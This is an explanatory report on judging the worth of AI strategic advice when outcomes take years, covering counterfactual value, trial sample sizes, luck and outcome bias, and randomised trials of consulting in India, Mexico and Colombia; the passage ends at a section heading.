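# Judging the Value of AI Strategic Advice When Results Take Years

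## What strategic advice is and what its value means

Strategic advice is a recommendation on a choice that commits an organisation's resources for years and is costly to reverse, such as which market to enter, which company to buy or which product line to close. Firms have long bought it from management consultants. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) puts the size of the consulting industry at several hundred billion dollars. Firms can now also ask an AI system. Advice from either source is hard to judge because the result takes years, and even then nobody can see how the firm would have done without the advice.

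A hypothetical manufacturer of industrial pumps has 400 employees and annual sales of €80 million, all in its home country. Its managers ask an AI adviser whether to open a sales office and a small assembly plant abroad. They give it the firm's accounts and some market data, and within a day it produces a 30-page report that recommends doing so. The report costs €50,000, including staff time. The plant takes over a year to build and customers in this trade change suppliers slowly, so the managers won't know for about five years whether the venture has paid off. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the model behind the adviser several times.

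Slow feedback is part of what makes a decision strategic. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes strategic decisions as choices among long-term courses of action that can determine a firm's performance. It lists delayed and noisy feedback among the main difficulties, along with high stakes, complexity and ambiguity. The paper contrasts these decisions with financial trading, where algorithms account for over 78% of decisions. Trading algorithms work on numbers, whereas strategists work mostly on text (news, market reports, customers' stories, memos), which computers handled badly until recently.

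A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, and in the process a big enough model learns to answer questions, summarise and reason. The documents also contain a lot of information useful to a strategist about consumers, competitors and strategy itself. Csaszar and colleagues note that a model trained on past text may repeat conventional strategies, and that a general-purpose model may miss what is particular to one firm.

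It is unclear how many firms ask an AI questions like the pump maker's. *AI Productivity Paradox Persists, and CFOs Eye 0.5M Layoffs* (Best Practice AI, 2026) cites a survey of 750 executives for the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that over half of firms had invested in AI. But that figure covers AI for any purpose, from customer service to coding. Some products are aimed at strategy. A rather promotional article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes how Xavier AI grew from a classroom tool into a commercial service that generates slide decks for strategy, management and marketing.

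### The value of a piece of advice

The value of advice is the client's result with the advice minus the result the same client would have had without it, net of what the advice cost:

value = Y(with advice) − Y(without advice) − cost

Y is whatever result the evaluator cares about. For the pump maker, Y is total profit over five years, after all the venture's expenses but before the adviser's fee. Suppose staying at home would earn €20 million, a successful entry €26 million, and an unsuccessful one €15 million. The firm follows the advice to enter, the entry succeeds, and the firm earns €26 million. The value of the advice still depends on what the managers would have done without it.

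| Without the advice, the managers would have | Five-year profit in that case | Value of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| stayed at home | €20 million | €5.95 million |
| sold abroad through a local distributor | €23 million | €2.95 million |
| built the same plant anyway | €26 million | −€0.05 million |

The middle column is the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same client without the advice, which nobody observes. The accounts look identical in all three cases, so a satisfied board could credit the adviser with a €6 million gain when the advice actually caused a small loss.

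Advice against entry is even harder to judge. If the adviser recommends staying at home and the firm complies, the firm earns its €20 million and builds no plant whose results could be assessed. It may have avoided a bad entry or missed a good one, and its accounts will not show which.

An evaluator also has to specify what "without the advice" means. The managers might otherwise have relied on their own judgment, or they might have hired a consultancy for €400,000. If the consultants would have recommended the same plant and the firm would have built it equally well, the AI adviser is worth €350,000 to the firm, the difference in fees. Two careful evaluators can therefore reach very different values if one compares the AI with no adviser and the other compares it with a consultancy.

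An evaluator can never observe how a single advised firm would have done without the advice, but can estimate the average for a group of advised firms by looking at similar firms that had none. This estimate is distorted if firms that seek advice already differ from those that do not, a problem called selection. Manufacturers that ask about foreign markets may already be growing faster than the rest, and would probably have kept growing whatever the adviser recommended. Or they may be asking because sales at home have collapsed, in which case a simple comparison makes the adviser look worse than it is.

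A randomised trial removes this problem by assigning the advice at random. If a researcher randomly picks 100 of 200 manufacturers and gives only those 100 the adviser, the two groups differ only by chance and by the advice, so the firms without it stand in for the missing counterfactual. The trial estimates the average effect of the advice, so it can't show whether the pump maker's own plant was a good idea.

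### From recommendation to result

Strategic advice affects profit through four steps: the adviser makes a recommendation, the firm accepts it, the firm carries it out, and the market responds. Good advice here means the best recommendation that the information available at the time supported. It can still lead to a bad result if something goes wrong at any of the four steps.

The trouble can start with the recommendation itself, even when the reasoning is sound. The pump maker's finance department may have supplied production costs that are two years out of date. An adviser that reasons correctly from those figures will recommend a plant that loses money on every pump. (One might reply that a really good adviser would have asked about the figures, and here it is a matter of judgment where the adviser's job ends.)

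Then the board has to agree. It may approve the foreign plant but halve the budget, or argue for two years while a rival enters the market. Someone inside the firm usually stands to lose from a strategic change. Here, the head of domestic sales has reason to resist, because the money for the plant would come from the domestic sales budget.

Implementation comes next, and the firm may hire the wrong country manager or choose a site with poor transport. In *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?*, Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* (2026) calls implementation a "contact sport" that only humans can play. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effect on society more than the progress of the technology will. This is one of the founding theses of their new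 research organisation, STABL, so it is more a starting assumption of their work than a finding from it.

Last, the market may respond badly for reasons no adviser could have foreseen, such as a new tariff or a fall in the currency. Suppose the AI adviser correctly puts the chance of a good market response at 70%. The expected profit from a well-run entry is then 0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × 15 = €22.7 million, compared with €20 million from staying home, so entry is the better bet. But on average, three of every ten firms that take this advice and carry it out well will end up €5 million worse off than if they had stayed home.

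The risks at each step also compound. Say the board has an 80% chance of accepting the plan, the managers a 70% chance of executing it well, and the market a 70% chance of responding as hoped. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%. If a botched launch costs the firm as much as a bad market would, the expected profit from going ahead drops to 0.49 × 26 + 0.51 × 15, or about €20.4 million, barely better than staying at home. So an adviser can be right about the foreign market and still give this firm a recommendation worth very little, because it overlooked how well the firm executes.

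Luck can also hide an adviser's poor judgment. If a board rejects a foolish plan, or a boom rescues it, the adviser's record shows no failure.

### Three things an evaluator can measure

An evaluator who can't wait five years will measure something else in the meantime, and people often run together three quite different measurements.

One meaning of value is the quality of the document. Experts can read the pump maker's report on the day it arrives and score it for clarity, coverage and logic. Csaszar and colleagues did something like this informally when they asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to analyse the competitive pressures on business schools. They found the answer comparable in depth and breadth to an MBA student's. They judged only the text, since no business school acted on the analysis and there was no result to examine.

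Another is the accuracy of the adviser's predictions. The report might forecast foreign sales of €12 million in the third year, and the managers can check that figure when the year is over, but only if they enter the market. They can't test forecasts about the option they reject. If they enter, that includes the forecast of profit from staying at home, on which the recommendation depends just as much. Even a perfect forecast may not be useful. If it only tells the managers what they already believed, it doesn't change what they do, and by the definition above its value is zero minus the fee.

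The third is whether acting on the advice improved the client's results. This is the value of the advice in the strict sense, and measuring it requires waiting for the results and estimating what would have happened without the advice. Advice can do very well on one of the three measures and very badly on another. For example, a two-line message warning that the largest rival is about to build next door would score badly as a document but might save the firm €5 million.

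Consultants' own measures of success mostly fall short of the third. Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 37 current and former consultants. They named cost reduction most often (39%), followed by revenue growth (26%) and profit margins (23%). A notable share of engagements had no formal measure. Lower costs and higher revenue are real results, but a client that merely tracks them observes only Y(with advice).

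### What clients may be buying

So far the pump maker has wanted an answer to a question, but consultants' clients don't always want one. What they want determines which Y an evaluator should look at. Bijnens and colleagues describe three views from the research literature, all of which can be true of the same project.

The first view is that clients buy knowledge. The adviser brings practices or facts the firm lacked, the firm does something it would not otherwise have done, and productivity or profit rises, at least in the long run.

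The second view is that clients buy legitimacy for a decision their managers have already made. Such advice can still have value. An outside endorsement may get a plan past a board that would have blocked it, or reduce the conflict over a change that was coming anyway. Both are differences between Y(with advice) and Y(without advice), though they have little to do with whether the analysis was any good. Source Global Research's *Consulting as audit* (2012) estimated that as much as 15% of all consulting was "validation". The estimate is old, and the category ranged from genuine research on a difficult issue to signing off what senior managers had in effect decided, so sign-off alone must have been a smaller share.

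The third view is that consulting helps some people inside the firm take income from others, whether managers from workers, owners from workers, or managers from owners. Economists call this rent-seeking. Labour productivity, a common measure of success, can conceal it. Labour productivity is value added per worker, and value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. If the pump maker sells €80 million of pumps and spends €50 million on materials and services, its value added is €30 million, or €75,000 for each of its 400 workers. Suppose the firm cuts 20 jobs on an adviser's recommendation and output holds steady. Labour productivity rises about 5%, to about €78,900. The 20 saved salaries might go to the owners as profit, to the managers as bonuses or to the remaining workers as raises. To tell these outcomes apart, an evaluator also has to look at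 wages and labour's share of value added, as Bijnens and colleagues did for Belgian firms that hired strategy consultants.

Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor, one of STABL's founders, divide the product differently in an essay of November 2026. According to the summary in *Consulting firms were never really selling slides* (Neely, 2026), clients pay a consultancy for five things: analysis, judgment, coordination, credibility and accountability. Today's AI systems already do the analysis very well. Much of the fee pays for the other four, because a divisional head who will lose budget has to go along with the plan, a board has to feel confident enough to sign, and somebody has to answer for the plan if it fails. In the pump maker's case, the AI adviser delivered the analysis and perhaps some of the judgment, and the managers had to find the rest themselves.

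If that is right, a test that compares an AI's report with a consultant's report covers only part of what the consultant sells. The essay's evidence is suggestive at best. Neely repeats the essay's figures, which are that spending on strategy consulting grew 2.3% in 2025 and should grow 4% in 2026. This growth could mean that clients are paying for more than analysis or that they are slow to switch, and nobody knows how fast spending would have grown without AI.

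Moshtagi and Kapoor also argue that analysis stops being an advantage once every competitor can buy it from the same model. There is some reason to think models do give different firms the same answer. Fortune (2026) reported on a study that tested seven models on workplace dilemmas across 15,000 simulations, such as whether a firm should use technology to automate jobs or to augment them. The models' choices usually clustered around the same fashionable option, when they should have varied if the models were responding to the details of each situation. In many cases, rewording the question or asking for pros and cons made little difference. A forced choice between two options is much cruder than a real consultation that includes a firm's accounts, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

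Value is harder to define when competing firms get the same advice. If ten pump makers are all advised to enter the same foreign market, prices there will fall, and each may earn less from the venture than the adviser forecast. The advice can still have positive value for each firm, because a firm that stayed out while the other nine went in might have done worse. A trial among direct rivals would have the same problem, because any business that the advised firms took from the unadvised ones would count as value, even if the industry as a whole gained nothing.

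## How many firms and years it takes to tell good advice from luck

A client that follows an adviser's recommendation learns only a little about the adviser from the result of one venture. Suppose the venture has a 30% chance of success with no advice or worthless advice, and a 40% chance with good advice. A success is then 4/3 as likely after good advice as after worthless advice (0.4/0.3), and a failure is 6/7 as likely (0.6/0.7). To update on the result, the client uses Bayes' rule and multiplies its prior odds that the advice was good by the matching ratio. A client that initially saw a 50% chance that the advice was good should move to 57% after a success or 46% after a failure.

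Adding clients strengthens the evidence slowly. Four successes among ten clients, the average result for a good adviser, multiply the odds that the adviser is good by (4/3)⁴ × (6/7)⁶, or about 1.25. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would typically take around 130 clients, even if the evaluator knew the 30% figure exactly.

### The size of a trial

In practice nobody knows the 30% figure, so the evaluator also needs a group of firms without the advice. The size of the two groups depends on two conventions. A 5% significance level means that if the advice does nothing, the study will wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For success rates of 30% and 40%, which average 35%, the standard formula gives

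n per group = [1.96 √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

or 712 firms in all. If a vendor enrols 100 firms a year, half of them without the advice, enrolment takes about seven years. If each venture needs five years to show a result, the last results arrive in year twelve. (A surrogate, an early measure used in place of the later outcome, could shorten the wait if it predicted that outcome well.)

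Recording only success or failure throws away information. For a continuous outcome, such as productivity, the formula is

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where δ is the effect the study should be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across firms. It follows from the standard error of the difference between two group averages, σ√(2/n), which is the typical gap that chance alone produces. The study reports an effect when the gap it observes exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

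A plausible δ is 3.6%, or about 0.036 in logarithms, which is the productivity gain that Bijnens and colleagues estimated for Belgian firms that hired consultants. If σ is 0.5 in log productivity, a firm one standard deviation above the average is about 65% more productive than the average firm. The trial then needs 15.68 × 0.25 / 0.0013, or about 3,000 firms in each group. The table varies these assumptions.

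| Assumed productivity gain among firms that act | Assumed share of advised firms that act | Adjusted for past productivity? | Firms per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 100% | no | about 3,000 |
| 3.6% | 100% | yes | about 1,500 |
| 3.6% | 30% | no | about 34,000 |
| 3.6% | 30% | yes | about 17,000 |
| 10% | 100% | no | about 390 |

The adjustment works because productive firms tend to stay productive. If past and later productivity correlate at r, subtracting what past productivity predicts leaves 1 − r² of the variance. The table assumes r = 0.7, which leaves 51% of the variance and roughly halves the number of firms needed.

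Low uptake increases the required number of firms far more. Firms that ignore the advice gain nothing from it, but the evaluator has to keep them in the advised group. Firms that act on advice may be better run than firms that don't, so counting only those that act would reintroduce selection bias. If 30% act, the average effect across the group falls from 3.6% to about 1.1%. The required number of firms is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it rises about elevenfold.

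A trial that is too small can also mislead. With 100 firms per group and the assumptions in the table's first row, the chance of detecting the 3.6% gain is about 8%. The estimate would have to be at least 0.14 in logs, nearly four times the true effect, to be statistically significant. A trial of this size will therefore probably find no significant gain whether or not the advice works, and any significant gain it does find will be far too large.

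Watching one client for longer does not solve the problem either. If a firm's log productivity differs from its usual level by 0.15 in a typical year, independently from one year to the next, an evaluator who knew the usual level would still need about 136 years to detect a lasting 3.6% gain with 80% power. Real booms and slumps last for several years, so the true figure is higher.

### Luck in long track records

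Prospective clients are more likely to see a vendor's best cases than a trial, but even a company's decade of success may be luck. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) calculated how often such records arise by chance. It measured the performance of US companies from 1965 to 2008 by return on assets (income divided by the book value of assets) and by Tobin's q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. It modelled luck as a Markov chain, a random process in which a firm's rank next year depends only on its rank this year. More firms stayed near the top than the chain would generate, so some of them probably were better. But the chain also generated enough impressive records to fool many observers.

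The blog post *Business Success Is Mostly Luck And Not Managerial Excellence* (2009) reproduces figures from an earlier version of the paper. Among 856 firms with 11 years of data, 45 ranked in the top tenth in at least five years. Chance alone would produce about 37 such firms, so each of the 45 had an 82% probability of being a false positive.

That 37 is surprisingly high. If every year were an independent draw with a 10% chance of landing in the top tenth, only two or three of the 856 firms would get there five times. But good years cluster, and luck can be part of the reason. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) points out that a firm with one lucky year starts the next with an advantage. But patents and good management also make a high rank last. If the probabilities in the chain reflect how real firms move between ranks, they already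 include some of the persistence that patents and management produce, so the 82% overstates the role of luck.

Raynor and Ahmed (2013), in *Three Rules for Making a Company Truly Great*, used this approach to set thresholds. To count as a top performer, a firm with 10 years of data had to be in the top 10% for return on assets in all ten. A firm with 45 years of data needed 16 such years. Of more than 25,000 companies that traded on US exchanges between 1966 and 2010, 174 passed. Another 170 passed a similar test for staying in a somewhat lower band. Raynor and Ahmed also checked the companies held up as models in 19 well-known studies of business success, and barely 12% met even the lower standard.

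A firm's record can pass these tests without showing what caused it. Raynor and Ahmed, who both worked for the consultancy Deloitte, then compared 27 firms in nine industries to find out what the best had done differently. Acquisitions, customer focus, innovation and risk-taking did not separate the best from the average. Raynor and Ahmed then settled on broader rules, such as competing on something other than price. These rules may be right, but they need to be tested on different firms because they were chosen only after other explanations had failed on these 27. It is at least as hard to isolate an adviser's role in a client's success.

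A record of correct bold predictions can be misleading. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010), a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts all support the conclusion that correctly predicting a rare event may be a sign of poor judgment. Forecasters who overreact to every hint predict rare events often, so they are right about more of them than forecasters who weigh all the evidence and seldom predict one. In the professional forecasts, which covered interest rates and inflation and came from the *Wall Street Journal*, the analyst with the most correct extreme predictions (six) was off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

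Two hypothetical AI advisers each assess 100 markets, of which five will boom. The cautious one predicts three booms and gets two right. The excitable one predicts 40 and gets four right. The excitable adviser has twice as many successes to advertise, but it has made 37 errors (36 false alarms and one miss) against the cautious adviser's four. Which adviser is better depends on the stakes. If catching a boom earns €100 million and a false alarm costs €1 million, the excitable one is better for the client. Denrell and Fang's field evidence concerns accuracy, but in strategy a few large wins can outweigh many mistakes. An evaluator therefore needs the full list of predictions and their costs, not just a selection of hits.

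### How results colour judgment

One alternative is to ask people who know the firm whether the advice was good. If they already know how the firm has done, their answers are suspect because of the halo effect, the tendency to infer specific qualities from a general impression. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes how *Fortune* ranked Dell first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, with results slumping, commentators blamed complacency and hubris. Yet Dell had been looking for new markets since the late 1990s and had chosen ones that suited its strength in manufacturing. The paper also cites an experiment in which Barry Staw told groups they had performed well or badly, when all had done about equally well. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion and better communication.

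The same problem affects famous business books. For *In Search of Excellence* (1982), Tom Peters and Robert Waterman picked 43 excellent companies and looked for what they had in common, relying partly on press accounts and interviews. Over the next five years, only a third of the companies grew faster than the stock market. Of the 35 with profit data, 30 became less profitable. Rosenzweig acknowledges, in discussing a later book, that some decline is normal for any group picked at its peak. Rivals also catch up. Still, such a sharp fall suggests that Peters and Waterman had not found the causes of lasting success.

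A bigger sample doesn't correct for the halo effect, in which managers who know their results judge the advice by them. Rosenzweig distinguishes noise, random errors that average out as data accumulate, from bias, which pushes every observation the same way. The sample sizes above deal only with noise. If 3,000 managers rate an adviser after seeing their annual results, the average rating will be very precise but still biased by those results.

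Knowing the result also distorts judgments of a single decision, even when the judge has all the facts. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this effect, called outcome bias, in five experiments. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but had an 8% risk of death. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said outcomes should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias.

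Two more medical experiments, with 41 and 29 participants, produced the same pattern, with gaps of roughly 3 to 5 points on a scale from −30 to 30. Participants in the second experiment also predicted physicians' future competence, and rated those whose patients had done well 3.4 points higher out of 100.

The remaining two experiments used gambles, which are closer to business decisions. Forty people judged choices such as taking $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On the same scale from −30 to 30, they rated a gamble 9.9 points higher if it won, and a choice 5.0 points higher if the option not taken would have turned out badly. By the same logic, an adviser that tells a firm to stay out of a foreign market will look wiser if a rival's plant there fails.

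In the last experiment, 111 students read about a fellow student who bet on the colour of a card for both of them, with red paying $20 each. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the fellow student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let this person choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the loser had chosen better, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck was a reason to leave it, while the winner left after drawing a red one.

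Baron and Hershey used small samples, mostly of students judging invented cases, so their experiments can't show how strong the bias is in a boardroom. But Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 people and found the same basic effect, which they report in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

Baron and Hershey still accept results as fair evidence when the judge knows little about what the decision-maker knew, or when there is a series of similar decisions to learn from. A client that has the adviser's full reasoning can do better by assessing the decision as it stood when it was made. Rosenzweig suggests asking whether the managers had gathered the right information, made reasonable assumptions and considered the full range of possible outcomes.

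### When detection gets easier

The sample sizes above assume modest effects. If AI advice doubled the success rate from 30% to 60%, a trial would need only 42 firms per group, but doubling is a large effect to expect from advising managers who already know their business. A trial of that size would also miss most smaller gains, including many that would easily cover a €50,000 fee.

Testing the advice on many firms is more promising, because one AI model can advise thousands of firms in a year, which no consultant can do. But when advised firms can take business from unadvised rivals, the evaluator may have to randomly assign whole markets to receive advice or not. Firms in the same market tend to rise and fall together, so their results are not fully independent. The required number of firms then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of firms per market and ρ is the share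 of the variation in results that lies between markets. With 20 firms per market and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which raises the requirement from 3,000 firms per group to 8,700.

Skill should be easier to see in mutual funds than in strategy, because fund managers make many similar decisions and investors can follow their returns closely. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, separated skill from luck and estimated that 75% of funds neither beat nor trailed their benchmark after expenses. They found a significant proportion of skilled funds before 1996 and almost none by 2006. Even with so many decisions to study, researchers disagree about whether funds outperform. *Luck versus skill* examines two influential studies that used similar data and the same general method. One found that many funds outperform, while the other found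 no advantage for active management. Mutual funds are an imperfect comparison with strategy, since financial markets compete away an edge unusually fast.

Better baseline data also reduce the number of firms needed. If past productivity correlated at 0.9 with the later result, the adjusted trial would need about 575 firms per group rather than 1,500. But the correlation is likely to weaken over five years, and at 0.5 the number rises to about 2,300.

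Together these improvements could make a trial feasible. If firms that act gain 10%, 80% of firms act, and the correlation with past productivity is 0.7, about 310 firms per group would be enough, provided the evaluator can assign firms individually. An evaluator can recruit firms that are likely to act and collect better data on them, but whether those firms gain 10% depends on the advice.

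## Randomised trials of human consulting

Researchers have run randomised trials of human consulting in India, Mexico, Colombia and Nigeria. These trials could reliably detect only large effects, because they are far smaller than the size calculated above for detecting a 3.6% gain. The table describes the three with the longest follow-up.

| | India | Mexico | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 17, with 20 plants in the experiment | 432 | 159 |
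| Average employees per firm | about 270 | 14 | 59 |
| Consulting | one month of diagnosis, then four months of help on site | four hours a week for a year | 500 hours alone, or 408 hours in a small group |
| What the control group got | the diagnosis and recommendations | nothing | the diagnosis and a plan |
| Price to the firm | free | 10–30% of cost | free |
| Last results | about eight years later | about five years later | eight to ten years later |

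In the Indian and Colombian trials, the control firms also received recommendations, so these trials measure how much a consultant's further help adds to a written plan. Only the Mexican trial compares firms that were offered advice with firms that were not.

### Weaving mills near Mumbai

For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues worked with family-owned firms that wove cotton cloth. They tracked 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines before they break and keeping track of old yarn. At the start, the plants used about a quarter of these practices. Many plants collected information but ignored it. For example, 93% of the treated plants recorded quality defects, but none had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them.

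An international consultancy spent a month in each of the 20 plants and gave each one detailed recommendations. In the 14 treated plants, the consultants then spent four months helping managers carry out the recommendations. By August 2010, use of the practices had risen by 38 percentage points in the treated plants and by 12 points in the control plants, which had received the recommendations and some light advice in return for their data. Average use did not change among over 100 other mills in the area. So the recommendations probably had some effect by themselves, though about a third as much as recommendations plus help.

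The treated firms' output rose 9.4% relative to the control firms, and their productivity rose about 17%. The researchers estimated that this raised annual profit by $325,000 per plant. David McKenzie, who worked on the Indian and Colombian trials, values the consulting at $250,000 per firm in the World Bank blog post *The large and sustained impacts of Group Consulting on firm performance*. If both figures are right, the consulting would have paid for itself within a year even at full price.

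The researchers returned in January 2017, and all 17 firms took part again, although one treated firm was closing after its owner's death. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports how many of the 38 practices the plants still used.

| Share of practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

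The treated plants had lost 40% of their original improvement and the control plants two-thirds of theirs. The unadjusted gap between them narrowed from 20 points to 14. After adjustment for each plant's starting score in a regression, the estimated gap was about 20 points in both years, with a standard error of 6 points in 2017.

The usual formulas for significance can fail with so few firms, so the researchers also ran a permutation test. A computer randomly reassigns the labels "treated" and "control" among the firms thousands of times and counts how often the gap is as large as the real one. For the 2017 gap in practices, this happened in 0.7% of the reassignments, so luck in the original assignment is an unlikely explanation.

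Practices that quickly improved quality or reduced stock tended to last. All 20 plants that had started recording defects by type still did so, and all ten that had taken up preventive maintenance had kept it up. But all seven plants that had started displaying written procedures for weaving had stopped, and seven of the 13 that had started daily meetings about defects no longer held them. In the treated plants, a change of plant manager accounted for about 60% of the practices dropped. Many of the others lapsed because directors had become too busy.

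The evidence on performance in 2017 is thinner. The researchers had only two months of consultants' time, so they counted looms and workers instead of collecting detailed output data. Looms per worker had risen 51% more in the treated firms than in the control firms, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from about 15% to 98%. They inferred that labour productivity was 35% higher, using an earlier survey of 94 mills that related looms per worker to output per worker. They had no profit figures, so they could not tell whether the gain of $325,000 a year lasted.

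Before the return visit, the four researchers and three of the consultants predicted what they would find. On average, they expected the treated plants to be using 40% of the practices, but the actual figure was 46%. Two of the researchers had worked at a large consultancy where people assumed that such improvements lasted about three years.

### Small businesses in Puebla

The Mexican trial tested a looser kind of advice on much smaller firms. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, started with 432 businesses in the state of Puebla that had expressed interest in subsidised consulting, and randomly chose 150 to receive an offer. Nine local consulting firms provided the advice, and each owner agreed on the topics with the consultant. Of the eight clients the researchers examined closely, six had worked on a mission statement,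 five on accounting and five on who was responsible for what. Two had reconsidered where to sell, and one had worked out which products made the most money.

Only 80 of the 150 firms accepted the offer. Most of those that declined said they could no longer afford even the subsidised fee. Before the programme began, the firms that accepted were already about 2.4 times as productive as those that declined, given their workers and assets. Bruhn and colleagues avoided this selection bias by comparing all 150 firms with the 282 in the control group, so their averages include the 70 firms that received no consulting from the programme.

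A survey soon after the programme ended found modest gains. Productivity was 0.21 standard deviations higher in the treated group (standard error 0.11) and return on assets was 0.22 higher (standard error 0.13). Both estimates are of borderline statistical significance, and the result for return on assets depended on the method. The survey found no clear change in sales or the number of employees.

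Social security records for 2010 to 2014, by contrast, indicate that the offer of consulting raised employment by nearly six workers per firm, or 57%, and the wage bill by 72%. Bruhn and colleagues give a standard error of only 1.3 workers, which makes the employment gain look very secure.

The employment estimate is much less secure than it appears. To protect confidentiality, the agency released only averages and standard deviations for each group in each year, so the estimate rests on 14 averages. The calculation treats these as independent, although the same firms appear every year. In 2013, when the gap was widest, the treated firms averaged 16.7 employees and the control firms 10.0. If consulting had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 36% of the time. The standard deviation among the 89 treated firms in the records was 90 employees, so a single firm that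 had grown to about 800 employees could account for the whole gap. The researchers couldn't check this without data on individual firms.

Firms may also have registered more of their existing workers rather than hired new ones. Bruhn and colleagues reply that more honest reporting would have appeared quickly, but the gap only opened in 2011. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address the outlier problem.

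### Auto parts makers in Colombia

A trial of 159 Colombian auto parts makers compared two ways of delivering similar advice. Every firm first received a diagnosis of its management and a plan for improvement. A third of the firms then got individual consulting, which cost $28,950 per firm. The same consulting organisation advised another third in groups of three to eight, at about $10,500 per firm. The rest got no further help.

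Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020) found in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* that individual and group consulting both improved management, raising the use of 141 practices by eight to nine percentage points. But over the next three to four years, only group consulting clearly increased sales, profits and employment.

The same researchers later followed the firms through government records. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) reports effects that appear to grow. The table gives their estimates for the 120 firms in the national manufacturing survey, with standard errors in brackets.

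| Effect compared with the control group | To 2018 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group consulting: annual sales, million pesos | 1,582 (662) | 1,944 (953) | 2,866 (1,413) |
| Group consulting: annual profits, million pesos | 646 (282) | 677 (436) | 1,127 (636) |
| Group consulting: share of firms exporting, percentage points | 10 (7) | 13 (10) | 24 (10) |
| Individual consulting: annual sales, million pesos | 314 (611) | 514 (1,021) | 1,643 (1,488) |

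The last estimate for group consulting amounts to 55% more sales, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 108%. The standard errors rise along with the estimates because differences between firms grow over time. A constant effect would fit the data about as well as a growing one.

Part of the gain comes from firms staying in business. By September 2024, 89% of the firms that had group consulting were still operating, compared with 75% of the control firms and 68% of those that had individual consulting. The difference between group consulting and the control group is marginally significant (p = 0.07). Group consulting seems to have helped the worst-managed firms most, but each arm of the trial had only about a dozen of those.

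Iacovone and colleagues count a closed firm's sales and profits as zero. This makes sense if the aim is to find the programme's total effect, but it mixes survival with growth. Among firms that stayed open, the estimated gain from group consulting was 28% for sales and, when measured in logarithms, only about 2% for profits. Neither is statistically significant. (A summary by the research organisation that helped run the trial, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia*, wrongly presents the larger figures of 55% and 48% as gains among surviving firms.)

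Even so, group consulting looks like a bargain. The estimated average gain in profits is $475,000 a year per firm in the working paper and $382,000 in McKenzie's blog post, for a one-time cost of about $10,500. The consulting would be worth that cost even if the true gain were a small fraction of either estimate.

Individual consulting may still have worked. Its long-run estimates are about half as large as those for group consulting, and for sales and profits they are not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the group estimates. Among surviving firms, individual consulting would have had to raise sales by about 57% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Groups might do better because managers could compare their factories with others, and a year later over half of the firms still talked to other members of their group. But the difference between the two sets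 of estimates could also be due to chance.

### Alternatives to consulting and the average effect

A firm without a consultant may find the same expertise elsewhere. *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) compared four kinds of help offered to small firms in Nigeria: training, consulting, a worker with the missing skills (insourcing), and an outside specialist to do the work (outsourcing). Over two years, insourcing and outsourcing both did better than training, and at least as well as consulting at half the cost. Advice that looks valuable compared with nothing may therefore look poor compared with hiring someone who already knows how to do the job.

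The average effect of such programmes is probably smaller than the most striking results above. *Small Business Training to Improve Management Practices in Developing Countries* (McKenzie, 2021) pools randomised trials of business training and estimates that it raises sales and profits by 5% to 10% on average. Training is usually cheaper and less intensive than consulting, so this is only a rough benchmark. But intensive help can also fail. Bruhn and colleagues cite a trial of one-on-one consulting for tailors in Ghana, which found negative effects at first and none in the long run.

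Small trials also tend to overestimate the effects they detect (see the previous section). The true gain in Colombia could easily be 20% rather than 55%, though 20% would still be large for a business programme.

### Why the date of measurement matters
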